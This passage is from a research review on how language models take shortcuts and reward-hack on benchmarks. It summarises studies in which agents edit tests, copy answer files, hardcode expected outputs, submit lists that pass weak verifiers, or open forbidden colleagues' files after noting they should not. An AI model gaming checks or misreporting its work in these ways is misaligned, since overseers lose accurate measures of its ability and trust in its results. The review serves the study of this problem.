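The tiers differ in their sources and the kinds of answers they require, as well as in difficulty. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these differences can matter. It contains 500 physics problems, each of which must be answered with a single symbolic expression. The answer to one is the tension in a string, 2mg + 4mv₀²/l, and a guess earns full credit only if both terms and both coefficients are right. The best model tested solved 36.9% of the problems, compared with 61.9% for physics students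 at Peking University.

In Ren and colleagues' audit, PHYBench has the lowest shortcut rate, at 16%, even though it is a hard benchmark. HLE mathematics has the highest, at 42%. Part of this gap comes from the subject, since the rate on HLE physics is 27%. When they pooled all the benchmarks and ordered the problems by difficulty, the shortcut rate rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to answer format, which they think suppresses shortcuts more effectively than difficulty does.

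The format may also affect how often a shortcut gives the right answer. On a core set of contest and HLE problems, three leading models scored 53 points of accuracy in mathematics, 11 of them through shortcuts. In physics, where a guessed formula is usually wrong, shortcuts supplied only 1.4 of 28 points.

A low shortcut rate doesn't guarantee that a model understands the physics. Qiu and colleagues gave models a partial solution containing a deliberate mistake and asked them to continue. When the mistake was a sign error, accuracy fell from 94% to 15% for OpenAI's o1-preview and from 97% to 39% for DeepSeek-R1, because they often continued from the faulty line. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy barely changed. Qiu and colleagues call the failure "superficial reasoning", meaning that the model matches a familiar pattern without grasping the situation. A solution produced this way can look like an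 ordinary derivation, so an audit for shortcuts might well pass it.

The best way to isolate the effect of difficulty would be to compare easier and harder problems from the same benchmark. Ren and colleagues report that the shortcut rate falls on the easier items within each set, but they give no figures. Topic can confound even this comparison. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), IMO-Bench has 400 short-answer problems at four levels of difficulty. Of the 115 problems at the top level, 93 are in combinatorics or number theory, compared with 6 of the 30 at the bottom. In these fields, a solver can often compute small cases and guess the rest, so a higher shortcut rate on the harder problems could partly reflect their topics.

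The rates also depend on what counts as a shortcut. If the judges flagged many solutions like the search for six consecutive primes, which did establish its answer, the mathematics rates would be too high. But numerical search and enumeration make up only 16% of the mathematical shortcuts. If all of these were sound, the rate would drop from 38% to about 32% on contest problems and from 41% to about 35% on HLE, still far above the 0.5% on textbook problems.

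### False steps and missing steps

An older kind of audit looks for mistakes instead of shortcuts. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise to find the first faulty step, if any, in 3,400 solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Among solutions with a right answer, the share containing a faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K (school word problems), 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The rate was higher on the more difficult sets for every model.

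This is useful support for the trend, because at least three people agreed on every label and the figures cover only answers that earned credit. Harder problems have longer solutions, with more steps where a mistake can occur, but length explains little of the rise. If every step within a set carried the same risk, that risk would be about 0.7% on GSM8K and nearly 9% on Omni-MATH. As in the later audit, however, the four sets differ in source as well as difficulty, and the models were much weaker than today's.

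Ren and colleagues argue that a faulty step and a shortcut are different. For example, bisection finds the root of an equation by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. A model can carry out bisection without error and still skip the analysis that the problem tests.

To test the difference, Ren and colleagues ran a step checker modeled on *ProcessBench* on 109 shortcuts and 117 clean solutions, all with right answers. The checker missed 14.7% of the shortcuts and, more seriously, flagged 53% of the clean solutions for local slips. Ren and colleagues put its precision, the share of its flags that were shortcuts, at about 42%, but their counts imply about 60% for this sample. The lower figure would fit a collection with a smaller proportion of shortcuts. At either precision, the checker is a poor detector of shortcuts. It may have caught as many as it did because *ProcessBench* counts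 a missing justification as a faulty step, and many shortcuts leave out a justification.

Yeadon and colleagues found so few unsound arguments in HLE physics largely because they did not count a step as false just for lacking a proof. Of the 24 right answers whose solutions contained an error, only 2 had a flaw in the argument that supported the answer. In the rest, the error was in an abandoned or repaired line of reasoning (8), a side remark (7), or a calculation that did not affect the result (7).

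One of those two was about which property in a certain group changes, and in which direction, when a player fits a mute to a violin's bridge. The relevant property was a resonance frequency, which goes down because the mute adds mass. The model correctly answered "down", but it based this on the decrease in amplitude.

Of the 154 right answers, two (1.3%) had flawed arguments. Ren and colleagues found a credited-shortcut share of 5.2% for three leading models on their core physics problems. The two figures are compatible because only the second counts recalled formulas with no derivation. Both suggest that shortcuts earn relatively little of the credit that leading models get in physics.

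### Other evidence on difficulty

No other team appears to have repeated the three-tier audit. Naboulsi (2026) discusses it in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* and considers its expert labeling stronger than the single-annotator labeling in Naboulsi's own study of invented references. Naboulsi agrees that the audit's rates are lower bounds and sees the behavior becoming more common in both studies as honest success gets harder.

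Naboulsi predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training would increase fabrication most on the questions where fabrication was most tempting. The rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, but not in the predicted pattern.

In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), individual open-weight models switched strategies more often as problems got harder, and weaker models switched more than stronger ones. Switching strategies is not itself a shortcut, and good mathematicians do it too. But in the elastic rope case, a switch came just before the shortcut, so more switching may at least create more opportunities for shortcuts.

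Two further audits cover only hard problems, so they can't show a trend, but they do show what shortcuts look like when the answer is difficult to guess. In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 reasoning traces by OpenAI's o3-mini-high on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems designed to resist guessing. Of the 13 traces that reached the right answer, most solved the problem as intended, but a substantial minority took shortcuts, which the paper calls "cheesing". In one, the model formed a correct conjecture by informal reasoning and applied it without trying to prove it. A complicated answer does little to prevent this, because the model still calculates the answer and skips only the proof that the calculation is valid.

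*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines 215 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, after excluding those with easily guessed answers. It counts right answers that depend on a clearly illogical step the model never acknowledges. One problem asks for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then concluded "after careful examination" that only n = 1 works, which is the right answer.

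In all three pairs tested, the model that reasons at length before answering took fewer of these illogical steps than the one that doesn't. The shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems on which they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with 18.8% overall. All of these problems come from the same difficult competition, so something besides general difficulty must make shortcuts more likely on some of them.

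## Experiments that change the difficulty or the grader

The three tiers of the audit differ in more than difficulty. An experiment can instead change only the difficulty or only the grader. Most such experiments use programming tasks or logic puzzles, where a computer can record whether a model took a shortcut. Researchers usually call taking such shortcuts reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

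### More work, same loopholes

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Kunvar Thaman tested 13 models as agents that could run commands, write programs and edit files on an isolated computer. The tasks fall into four families: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding datasets from fragments. Each family has six steps. A grader that the agent can't access recomputes the right answer. Separate rules check the full log of the agent's actions for exploits, such as copying from files meant for the grader, altering the code that measures performance, or making up the output of a skipped step. A run can be both correct and exploitative. The exploit rate includes failed exploits, so it corresponds to the shortcut rate, not the credited-shortcut share.

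Every step comes in a standard version and a hard version. The hard version has more data to process but, according to Thaman, no new exploits. A typical successful solution without exploits takes 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one.

| Share of runs with an exploit | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
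| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Mean of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The rate rises for all 13 models, which would happen about 1 time in 8,000 if each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall. For the models with the lowest rates, the rise is too small to mean much by itself. At Thaman's sample sizes, the 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 is about three runs.

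Besides adding work, the hard versions have tighter limits on time and memory, more decoy files and more hidden checks. Tighter limits make honest work harder, much as extra data does, and hidden checks should make an exploit less likely to earn credit. But the extra decoys may have added opportunities for exploits, since Thaman later removes decoys as part of closing the loopholes.

A longer task also gives an agent more chances to do something that the rules flag. The mean exploit rate doubled while the number of tool calls nearly doubled, so both versions had about 0.4 exploits per 100 calls. The results therefore fit a constant risk at every action about as well as they fit a growing preference for exploits. Longer tasks produce more exploits under either explanation, but a constant risk would not by itself support the claim that models turn to shortcuts because honest work takes more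 effort.

The reported rates also don't fit the stated sample sizes. Each model had 10 instances in each of four families, with six separately scored steps per instance, which makes 240 observations. Chains, in which the agent must complete several steps in a row, add another 35, for a total of 275. No whole number of exploits out of 240 or 275 gives the reported 11.8% for o3, 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero or 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. For example, 11.8% falls between 28 exploits (11.7%) and 29 (12.1%) out of 240, and between 32 (11.6%) and 33 (12.0%) out of 275.

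The rates for single families are further off. With 60 steps in a family, the lowest possible rate above zero is 1.7%, but Thaman reports many between 0.3% and 1.2%. A rate of 0.3% would need at least 286 observations in that family. The confidence intervals, though, match a total of 275. Perhaps there were more runs than the paper describes, or the rates were weighted in a way it doesn't explain. The paper also calls its excerpts of model reasoning verbatim in one place and synthetic reconstructions in another. It passed review at a leading conference, the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, but the exact figures need checking against the logs, which Thaman promised to release on publication. The general direction of the results is easier to believe because other experiments found the same direction.

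Roth and colleagues tested five models on three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, and most models used planted cheats more as the games got harder. A program detected the cheats with certainty. Extra disks made the Tower of Hanoi longer, while fewer allowed guesses in Wordle, a word-guessing game, lowered the chance of honest success without adding work. Both the length of a task and the chance of solving it honestly therefore seem to affect how often models cheat. Each combination of model, game and difficulty level had only ten runs, so a single cheat changes a rate by ten percentage points.

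Roth and colleagues also varied how hard it was to cheat. At the easiest setting, they told the model where the solution file was. At the hardest, they encrypted the file and placed it among decoys. Models cheated less when cheating was harder, as the effort-cost condition predicts.

Larger programming projects show a similar trend. *SpecBench* (2026) measures hacking as a gap, in percentage points, that can't be seen from the validation test score alone. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference program has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. The relationship is loose, and these are different tasks rather than harder versions of the same one. The study attributes the trend more to the growing number of parts that have to work together than to the difficulty of any single part.

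### Closing the loopholes

Thaman also kept the tasks the same and tested four changes to the environment. The first removed files that the agent did not need. The second protected the grading code and made the grader reject badly formed output. The third randomized file names or intermediate results, and the fourth checked the intermediate steps. Each change alone lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to between 3.8% and 5.2%. All four together lowered it to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that the agents completed correctly fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%.

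Another discrepancy is that the starting exploit rate is 6.5%, while the main results average 4.6%. The starting success rate of 83.2% nearly matches their average of 83.1%. If 4.6% is the right exploit rate, hardening lowered it by about 4 percentage points instead of nearly 6, which would still remove most exploits.

The stable success rate suggests that the agents did not need many of their exploits. In one log-searching task, o3 found an index of precomputed answers and copied them in two tool calls, where an honest solution takes about eight. Without the index, it solved the task honestly. This resembles the solver that tries a quick shortcut first on problems it could have solved by derivation.

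Hardening removes opportunities for shortcuts, so a rate of 0.8% does not show that the agents had become less willing to take them. The result may still be good news for benchmark designers, because on these tasks a better grader and a tidier workspace affected the shortcut rate more than the move from standard to hard tasks, without making honest work harder.

### Lists that pass as rules

The exploits so far involve files and tools, which most scientific benchmarks don't offer. Helff and colleagues studied a shortcut that needs only a written answer. Their puzzles describe several trains, the cars they pull, and whether each train goes east or west. The model must find a rule that explains the directions. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can also answer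 that train0 goes east and train1 goes west, which only repeats the data. Both answers pass if the verifier checks only whether each train gets the right direction.

To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars. In the example, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, but the colors and other attributes stay the same. They then check the same answer on the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is called train0 anymore. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The method is called isomorphic perturbation testing because the two puzzles are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under different names.

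The test needs no human or model judge, and it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. But it only detects answers that depend on names. A model could instead list each eastbound train by its own combination of colors, lengths and loads, and that list would still pass after the renaming.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles spread over 20 levels of complexity. Across all models, they found 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. These totals are a poor guide to a typical model, because one small model, GPT-5 nano, accounted for 331 of the 458, while the full GPT-5 accounted for only 4. Without GPT-5 nano, the number of shortcuts still rose, from about 4 in the lower ten levels to nearly 130 in the upper ten.

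We can also calculate the credited-shortcut share from the counts, using the original verifier as the grader. The GPT-5 mini results here are for its highest reasoning effort.

| | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano: puzzles solved with a real rule | 99% | 74% | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-5 nano: shortcuts, out of 250 puzzles | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| GPT-5 nano: credited-shortcut share | 0% | 17% | 83% | 96% |
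| GPT-5 mini: puzzles solved with a real rule | 100% | 100% | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini: shortcuts, out of 250 puzzles | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini: credited-shortcut share | 0% | 0.4% | 11% | 35% |

With the weak verifier, GPT-5 nano's score would fall only from 99% on the easiest puzzles to about 77% on the hardest, even though its real ability had fallen to 3%. Almost every answer that would have earned credit on the hardest puzzles was a list.

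Shortcuts increased mostly because the models more often failed to solve puzzles with a rule. In levels 6 to 10, GPT-5 nano took a successful shortcut on 57% of the puzzles it did not solve with a rule. In levels 16 to 20, that share rose to 76%, but the number of such puzzles nearly quadrupled. For GPT-5 mini, the share rose from 35% to 42% between the two upper groups of levels, while the number of such puzzles doubled. The best models in the audit of scientific solutions showed much the same pattern.

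Difficulty alone was not enough to produce shortcuts. GPT-4o failed almost all the puzzles in the upper ten levels but never answered with a list, and neither did any other model that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR. They conclude that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR. The contrast is suggestive, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open OLMo models that did receive RLVR also produced no shortcuts. Comparing two OLMo versions gives stronger evidence. OLMo-3 32B produced no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which received the same kind of training for longer, produced 13.

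The effect of reasoning effort is harder to explain. GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. This suggests that shortcuts are not only a way to save effort, since a list is about the easiest answer to write. A model first has to think of submitting a list, and a longer search may turn up that loophole as well as the rule. Over the same three settings, the share of the hardest puzzles that GPT-5 mini solved with a real rule rose from 8% to 44%. So extra effort increased both real solutions and shortcuts, and fewer answers earned nothing.

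Other tasks show a weaker effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings that range from programming to customer service and sales. All six models it compared used more exploits at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. For every model, more effort reduced exploits in at least one setting. Two Claude models used exploits at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

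### Training against a weak or a strong verifier

Helff and colleagues then ran the experiment that comes closest to showing a cause. They trained two copies of an open model with 7 billion parameters on the train puzzles, using the same method for about 500 steps and changing only the verifier that gave the reward. One copy earned its reward on the original puzzle, where a list passes, and the other on the renamed puzzle, where a list fails. Throughout training, the researchers recorded what each copy would have scored under both verifiers.

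For the copy with the weak verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the original puzzles kept rising, while the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end, the scores were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. If each answer earned either the full reward or none, about 35 of every 100 answers earned a reward that didn't require a real rule. For the copy with the strong verifier, the gap stayed close to zero.

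This result supports the conjecture by Ren and colleagues that outcome rewards can teach solution hacking, at least where the reward has a loophole. The delay is also consistent with the conjecture, since training can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has produced it. However, the experiment used one small model, one kind of puzzle and one run per verifier, and it did not vary the difficulty. A list also passes the weak verifier every time, while a guessed formula in physics usually fails, so training should reinforce guessing more slowly, and might not reinforce it at all if derivations succeed often enough.

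Comparisons of existing models give similar results but are less controlled. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked at four pairs of open models in which developers had made the second from the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model exploited more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because many of the training tasks were programming tasks. Greater skill may account for part of this, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything. Thaman found a larger gap between DeepSeek-V3, at 0.6%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 13.9%. These two models share their initial training but differ in everything afterwards, so reinforcement learning is only one possible cause.

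### When no honest answer earns credit

Making a task harder lowers the chance of honest success, and making it impossible lowers that chance to zero. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates impossible tasks from two well-known programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short contest problems) and SWE-bench (faults in real software projects). Both use automatic tests to decide whether a program is correct. The researchers changed these tests to contradict the written task description. In one example, the description implies that a function should return 2, but the altered test expects 3. They told the models to follow the description and to stop and report any flawed tests. A program that follows the description therefore fails, so a model can pass only by taking a shortcut.

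With one altered value per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Honest success was impossible in both, so something other than difficulty must explain why the model took shortcuts so much more often on SWE-bench. The two setups differed in several ways. On SWE-bench, the models had a full set of tools and worked in projects with many files, while on LiveCodeBench they wrote a single program without tools.

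Zhong and colleagues also varied the models' access to the tests on SWE-bench. When they hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. When the models could read the tests but not change them, honest performance recovered. Read-only access helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. Other models could still write programs that recognized a particular test and returned the expected result.

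Feedback had a smaller effect. When the models could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average pass rate on the solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on the impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%. Visible tests and failure messages help an honest solver find mistakes, but they also show a dishonest one what to aim for. The same is true of a science problem whose statement includes a number that solvers can check guesses against.

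This kind of cheating can be interpreted in more than one way. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CheatBench* that an obviously impossible task can leave a model unsure what the user wants, so it treats the test as broken and tries to repair it. Thaman similarly distinguishes impossible tasks, which measure whether a model can fabricate a solution, from solvable ones, which measure whether it chooses to. The instruction to stop and report flawed tests weakens the first objection, but a benchmark of solvable problems still puts the model in a different situation.

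Benchmarks can also contain impossible problems by accident. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three programming agents 154 difficult LiveCodeBench problems and let them see and edit most of the tests. It found that 9 were defective because the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. In one, the task is to find a pair of whole numbers with a certain property. For the simplest input, any positive whole number paired with 1 is correct, but the test accepts only 20250126 paired with 1, and a solver could not derive that number mathematically.

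The agents wrote expected answers directly into their programs far more often on the defective problems. The GPT-5 agent did so on 1 of 145 sound problems and 4 of 9 defective ones, the Claude Sonnet 4 agent on 3 of 145 and 3 of 9, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent on 0 of 145 and 2 of 9. Nine defective problems is a very small sample, but the gap is large and appears with all three agents. If a hard scientific benchmark has more defective items than an easy one, some of its extra shortcuts may be responses to broken problems rather than to deeper science. The comparison is imperfect because a model that cannot see the reference answer cannot match an arbitrary one.

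### When the shortcut gets harder too

In some experiments, harder problems led to fewer successful shortcuts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used two programming settings that differed only in whether the problems came from the easy or the hard part of LiveCodeBench. In both, one of the tests was wrong. Exploit rates on the easy problems were among the highest of all eight settings, while those on the hard problems were not. This is probably because an exploit counted only if the program passed every test, including the correct ones, so a model had to either solve most of the problem honestly or cheat on all the tests at once.

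*Countdown-Code* (2026) found something similar with small open models after RLVR training. It measured what share of the programs that passed the visible tests had cheated, which is a kind of credited-shortcut share. This share was at most 14% on problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and was higher for every model on HumanEval, an easier set. The paper attributes this to hacks also being harder to carry out on harder problems.

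These results fit the simple calculation of when a shortcut is worth taking. If a shortcut depends on the same skill as the honest solution, its chance of success falls on harder problems along with the chance of a derivation, and the credited-shortcut share need not rise. A planted answer file, however, works equally well on easy and hard problems, so experiments with planted files favor finding more shortcuts on harder tasks.

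Many scientific shortcuts lie in between. Recalling that a hanging elastic rope forms a parabola takes no more effort if the derivation is longer. But a model that guesses a formula from small cases has to solve those cases correctly, which may also be difficult on a harder problem.

### Do falling rates mean fewer shortcuts?

In the scientific audit, newer versions of a model usually took fewer shortcuts. Gabor and colleagues saw a similar decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, though they found no clear trend across all companies. They caution that a fixed set of problems becomes easier as models improve, and that models take fewer shortcuts on problems they can solve. In both studies, the shortcuts may have mostly shifted to harder tasks.

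Thaman's results include a small example of this. Two Claude models from late 2025 had no exploits on the standard tasks but a few on the hard ones. The train puzzles are a counterexample. GPT-5 failed to find a rule for 125 of the 250 puzzles in the top five levels, and answered only one of those 125 with a list. The much weaker GPT-5 nano gave a list 184 times. GPT-5 had many failures that could have led to shortcuts, so its low count can't be explained by the puzzles having become easy.

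Results from September 2026 make it difficult to believe in a general decline. *CheatBench*, by Phan and colleagues, tested nine recent agents on ten categories of work. Each task sets an expectation of honest work and includes a clue that leads to something the agent should leave alone, such as another candidate's answer. Acting on the clue counts as cheating even if the attempt fails, but just finding it does not. Two of the categories are scientific. In mathematical research, the agent has to prove an open conjecture by itself, but a background page links to a claimed proof. In protein design, it has to design a protein that binds to a given target, but it can access a colleague's designs.

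| Share of runs with a cheating attempt | Mathematical research | Protein design | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 20% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 70% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 95% | 70% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 78% |

(The last column also includes a category that measures how far a model's estimates shift towards the user's opinion, which is not a share of runs.)

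On a matched set of tasks, two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than their successors. They found fewer of the clues, and when they found one, they acted on it less often. Greater skill at exploring a computer can explain why the newer models found more clues, but not why they were more likely to act on the ones they found. These results don't contradict the decline in shortcuts in written solutions, because the older models may have been worse at finding and using files. But they show that a model's progress on one kind of shortcut may not carry over to another.

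Phan and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of their tasks, and they list difficulty as a factor that still needs study. Their mathematical research category is suggestive, because an open conjecture is about as hard as a task can be. All nine agents tried to cheat on more than half of these runs. Claude Opus 5.5 had rates of 20% or less in every other category, so this one accounts for over half of its total. Difficulty may not explain the high rates, though, because the categories also differ in how easy the clue is to find and how clearly the task implies independent work, and mathematicians routinely consult existing proofs.

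In one protein-design run, a shortcut followed repeated failures. An automatic check had rejected seven designs by Claude Opus 5. The agent then looked for a colleague's files, wrote that it should not look at or copy them, and opened one in its next action.

### From code and puzzles to derivations

Most of these experiments model contamination better than they model guessing. An agent that finds the answer file can tell that it has the answer, while a model that guesses a physics formula usually can't tell whether the guess is right. Most of the shortcuts in the scientific audit failed. A model therefore has less incentive to guess than to use an answer file, and training would reinforce guessing less.

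The closest equivalent in code to a guessed formula is what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a program that solved the problem by brute force for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, assuming that most large cases would have that answer. The agent wrote heuristic solutions for about 30 of the 145 sound problems, and 3 of them (about 10%) passed every test, including tests that it had not seen. That success rate is close to GPT-4.1's 7% on scientific problems. Gabor and colleagues did not count these solutions as reward hacking because they might be a model's best honest effort. Ren and colleagues would probably have counted many of them as shortcuts, so different definitions may explain part of the difference between hacking rates in code and in science.

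Another difference is that a programmer can run the program, while someone who derives a formula often has nothing to test it against. Thaman has some evidence that this matters. When agents completed chains of steps, exploits were rare in short chains and increased sharply at five steps. In every family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that agents became more willing to take shortcuts when they could no longer verify their work. If so, scientific derivations could be more prone to shortcuts than most programming tasks. But each model had only five chains of each length, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five represents about 5 chains out of 65. Exploits may also have increased because longer chains have more steps in which something can go wrong.

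The train puzzles resemble a scientific benchmark more closely in other respects. The model writes one answer without tools, and the verifier checks only the answer, not how the model reached it. But Helff and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to mathematical or causal reasoning.

Kimi K3 was tested on both kinds of task, which allows a rough comparison. It had one of the lowest shortcut rates in the audit of scientific solutions, at 12.3%, but in *CheatBench* it tried to cheat in 75% of the mathematical research runs and 95% of the protein-design runs. The definitions and tasks are very different, so the size of the gap means little, but a model's rate in one setting is a poor basis for predicting its behavior in the other. The experiments with agents show that extra work and weak graders can increase shortcuts. To measure how much they do so in scientific derivations,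 researchers would need versions of the same problem that take different numbers of steps to derive but have answers that are equally easy to guess. None of these studies includes such a set.

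## Experiments that forbid shortcuts or reward admitting failure

Researchers can also change the instructions without changing the problems or the answer key. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered contest and HLE problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, first with an ordinary prompt and then with each of four instructions against shortcuts. Each condition produced 1,008 answers.

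The ban-list instruction forbids each known kind of shortcut by name. The necessity instruction requires the model to show that its answer is necessary or unique. The guardrail instruction explains the grading rule and allows enumeration where that is the intended method. The pre-commit instruction requires the model to state its plan before it starts and to mark key steps as derived or guessed. All four let the model write "CANNOT SOLVE RIGOROUSLY" instead of answering, because a model that has to answer might hide its shortcuts.

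| Instruction | Accuracy | Shortcut rate | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Abstention | Accuracy when the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 41.5% |
| Ban-list | 38.3% | 10.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% | 44.1% |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 9.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% | 45.0% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% | 45.8% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% | 43.0% |

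(The last column is accuracy divided by the share of problems on which the models did not abstain.)

### Where the lost points came from

Pre-commit, the strictest instruction, lowered accuracy by 8.2 points but derivation-adjusted accuracy by only 3.4. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost score had never come from a derivation. They reason that if the models could have derived the answers they reached by shortcut, forbidding shortcuts should have raised derivation-adjusted accuracy. Instead, it fell slightly, and abstentions replaced the lost answers.

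The guardrail results fit this well. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points, credited shortcuts fell from 6.8 to 4.7 per 100 problems, and derivation-adjusted accuracy rose slightly. The pre-commit results fit less well, because 3.4 of the 8.2 lost points, about 40%, had counted as derivations.

Flat derivation-adjusted accuracy doesn't prove that a model was unable to derive more answers, because a model may abstain when the prompt allows it, even if it could derive the answer with more effort. Every instruction combined a warning against shortcuts with permission to give up, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The figures also show only net changes, so some shortcuts may have turned into derivations while a similar number of derivations turned into abstentions.

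The models were not very good at choosing when to give up. If they had abstained on a random 22.5% of the problems, accuracy would have fallen to about 32%, close to the 33.3% under pre-commit. But derivation-adjusted accuracy would have fallen to about 27%, well below the actual 31.3%. Pre-commit therefore removed shortcuts much more selectively than it removed wrong answers.

In physics, strict instructions mostly removed correct answers that the models had properly derived. Under the ordinary prompt, only 1.4 points of physics accuracy came from shortcuts, so there were few shortcuts to remove. Pre-commit still lowered derivation-adjusted accuracy from 26.7% to 20.9%. The necessity instruction produced the same abstention rate (9.6%) and shortcut rate (4.3%) as pre-commit, but left derivation-adjusted accuracy at 23.8%. Abstention alone therefore doesn't explain the loss under pre-commit.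 Having to announce a plan and label the steps may have made the models worse at solving the problems, although the three-point gap between the two instructions could also be chance.

Ren and colleagues describe derivation-adjusted accuracy as roughly flat for every subject and model, but under pre-commit it fell from 41.2% to 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. This drop accounts for most of the overall loss, since accuracy fell by about one point or less for the other two models. GPT-5.2 abstained most often, on 33.6% of the problems, and lost almost no derived answers.

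A lower shortcut rate could also mean the models learned to write up their shortcuts better. Ren and colleagues built the instructions and the judge from the same expert labels, so the instructions reveal much of what the judge checks. They also found that their first auditor tended to check whether a solution looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had done the essential steps.

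Overall accuracy fell under all four instructions, so better write-ups can't be the whole explanation. The chemistry results are more suspicious. Under the ban-list instruction, the models abstained on 21.3% of the chemistry problems, yet their accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.3% and their derivation-adjusted accuracy from 31.1% to 37.2%. The judges are weakest in chemistry, where they caught only 44% of the shortcuts that experts confirmed. A typical shortcut they miss is recalling a compound and then adding a tidy check. Experts could settle how much of the improvement comes from better write-ups by labeling a sample of solutions written under the new instructions.

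### Contest problems respond differently

On contest problems, forbidding shortcuts sometimes produced more derivations. In mathematics, the necessity instruction raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. In chemistry, the ban-list and guardrail instructions each raised it from 52.4% to 64.3%, a gain of only five answers out of 42. Ren and colleagues report no such gain on HLE problems.

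This may show whether the models try shortcuts before or after attempting a derivation. Forbidding shortcuts can lead a model to derive the answer only if it was trying shortcuts first, rather than after a derivation had failed. The results suggest that the models sometimes try shortcuts first on contest problems, while on HLE the shortcuts that earn credit are mostly on problems where the models could not derive the answer.

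The evidence for this is thin. The mathematics figure comes from one of four instructions, and Ren and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Across all the mathematics problems, the necessity instruction raised derivation-adjusted accuracy by only 0.9 points. This accuracy must have fallen on the HLE problems unless contest problems made up less than about a fifth of the set. On a subset that Ren and colleagues call challenging, the strictest instruction lowered derivation-adjusted accuracy from 41.2% to 35.2%. Harder problems may therefore make a model more likely to give up on a derivation it could have finished.

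### Subtracting points for wrong answers

None of the four instructions set a penalty for wrong answers, but their results can be used to calculate how large a penalty would make each one raise the total score. The guardrail instruction reduced right answers by 1.7 per 100 problems and wrong answers by 11.4. If a right answer earns one point, it would raise the score with any penalty above about 0.15 points per wrong answer. For the pre-commit instruction, the threshold is about 0.57 points.

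Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by a company that compares AI models, deducts a full point for each wrong answer. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer carries no penalty. The company also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered in part.

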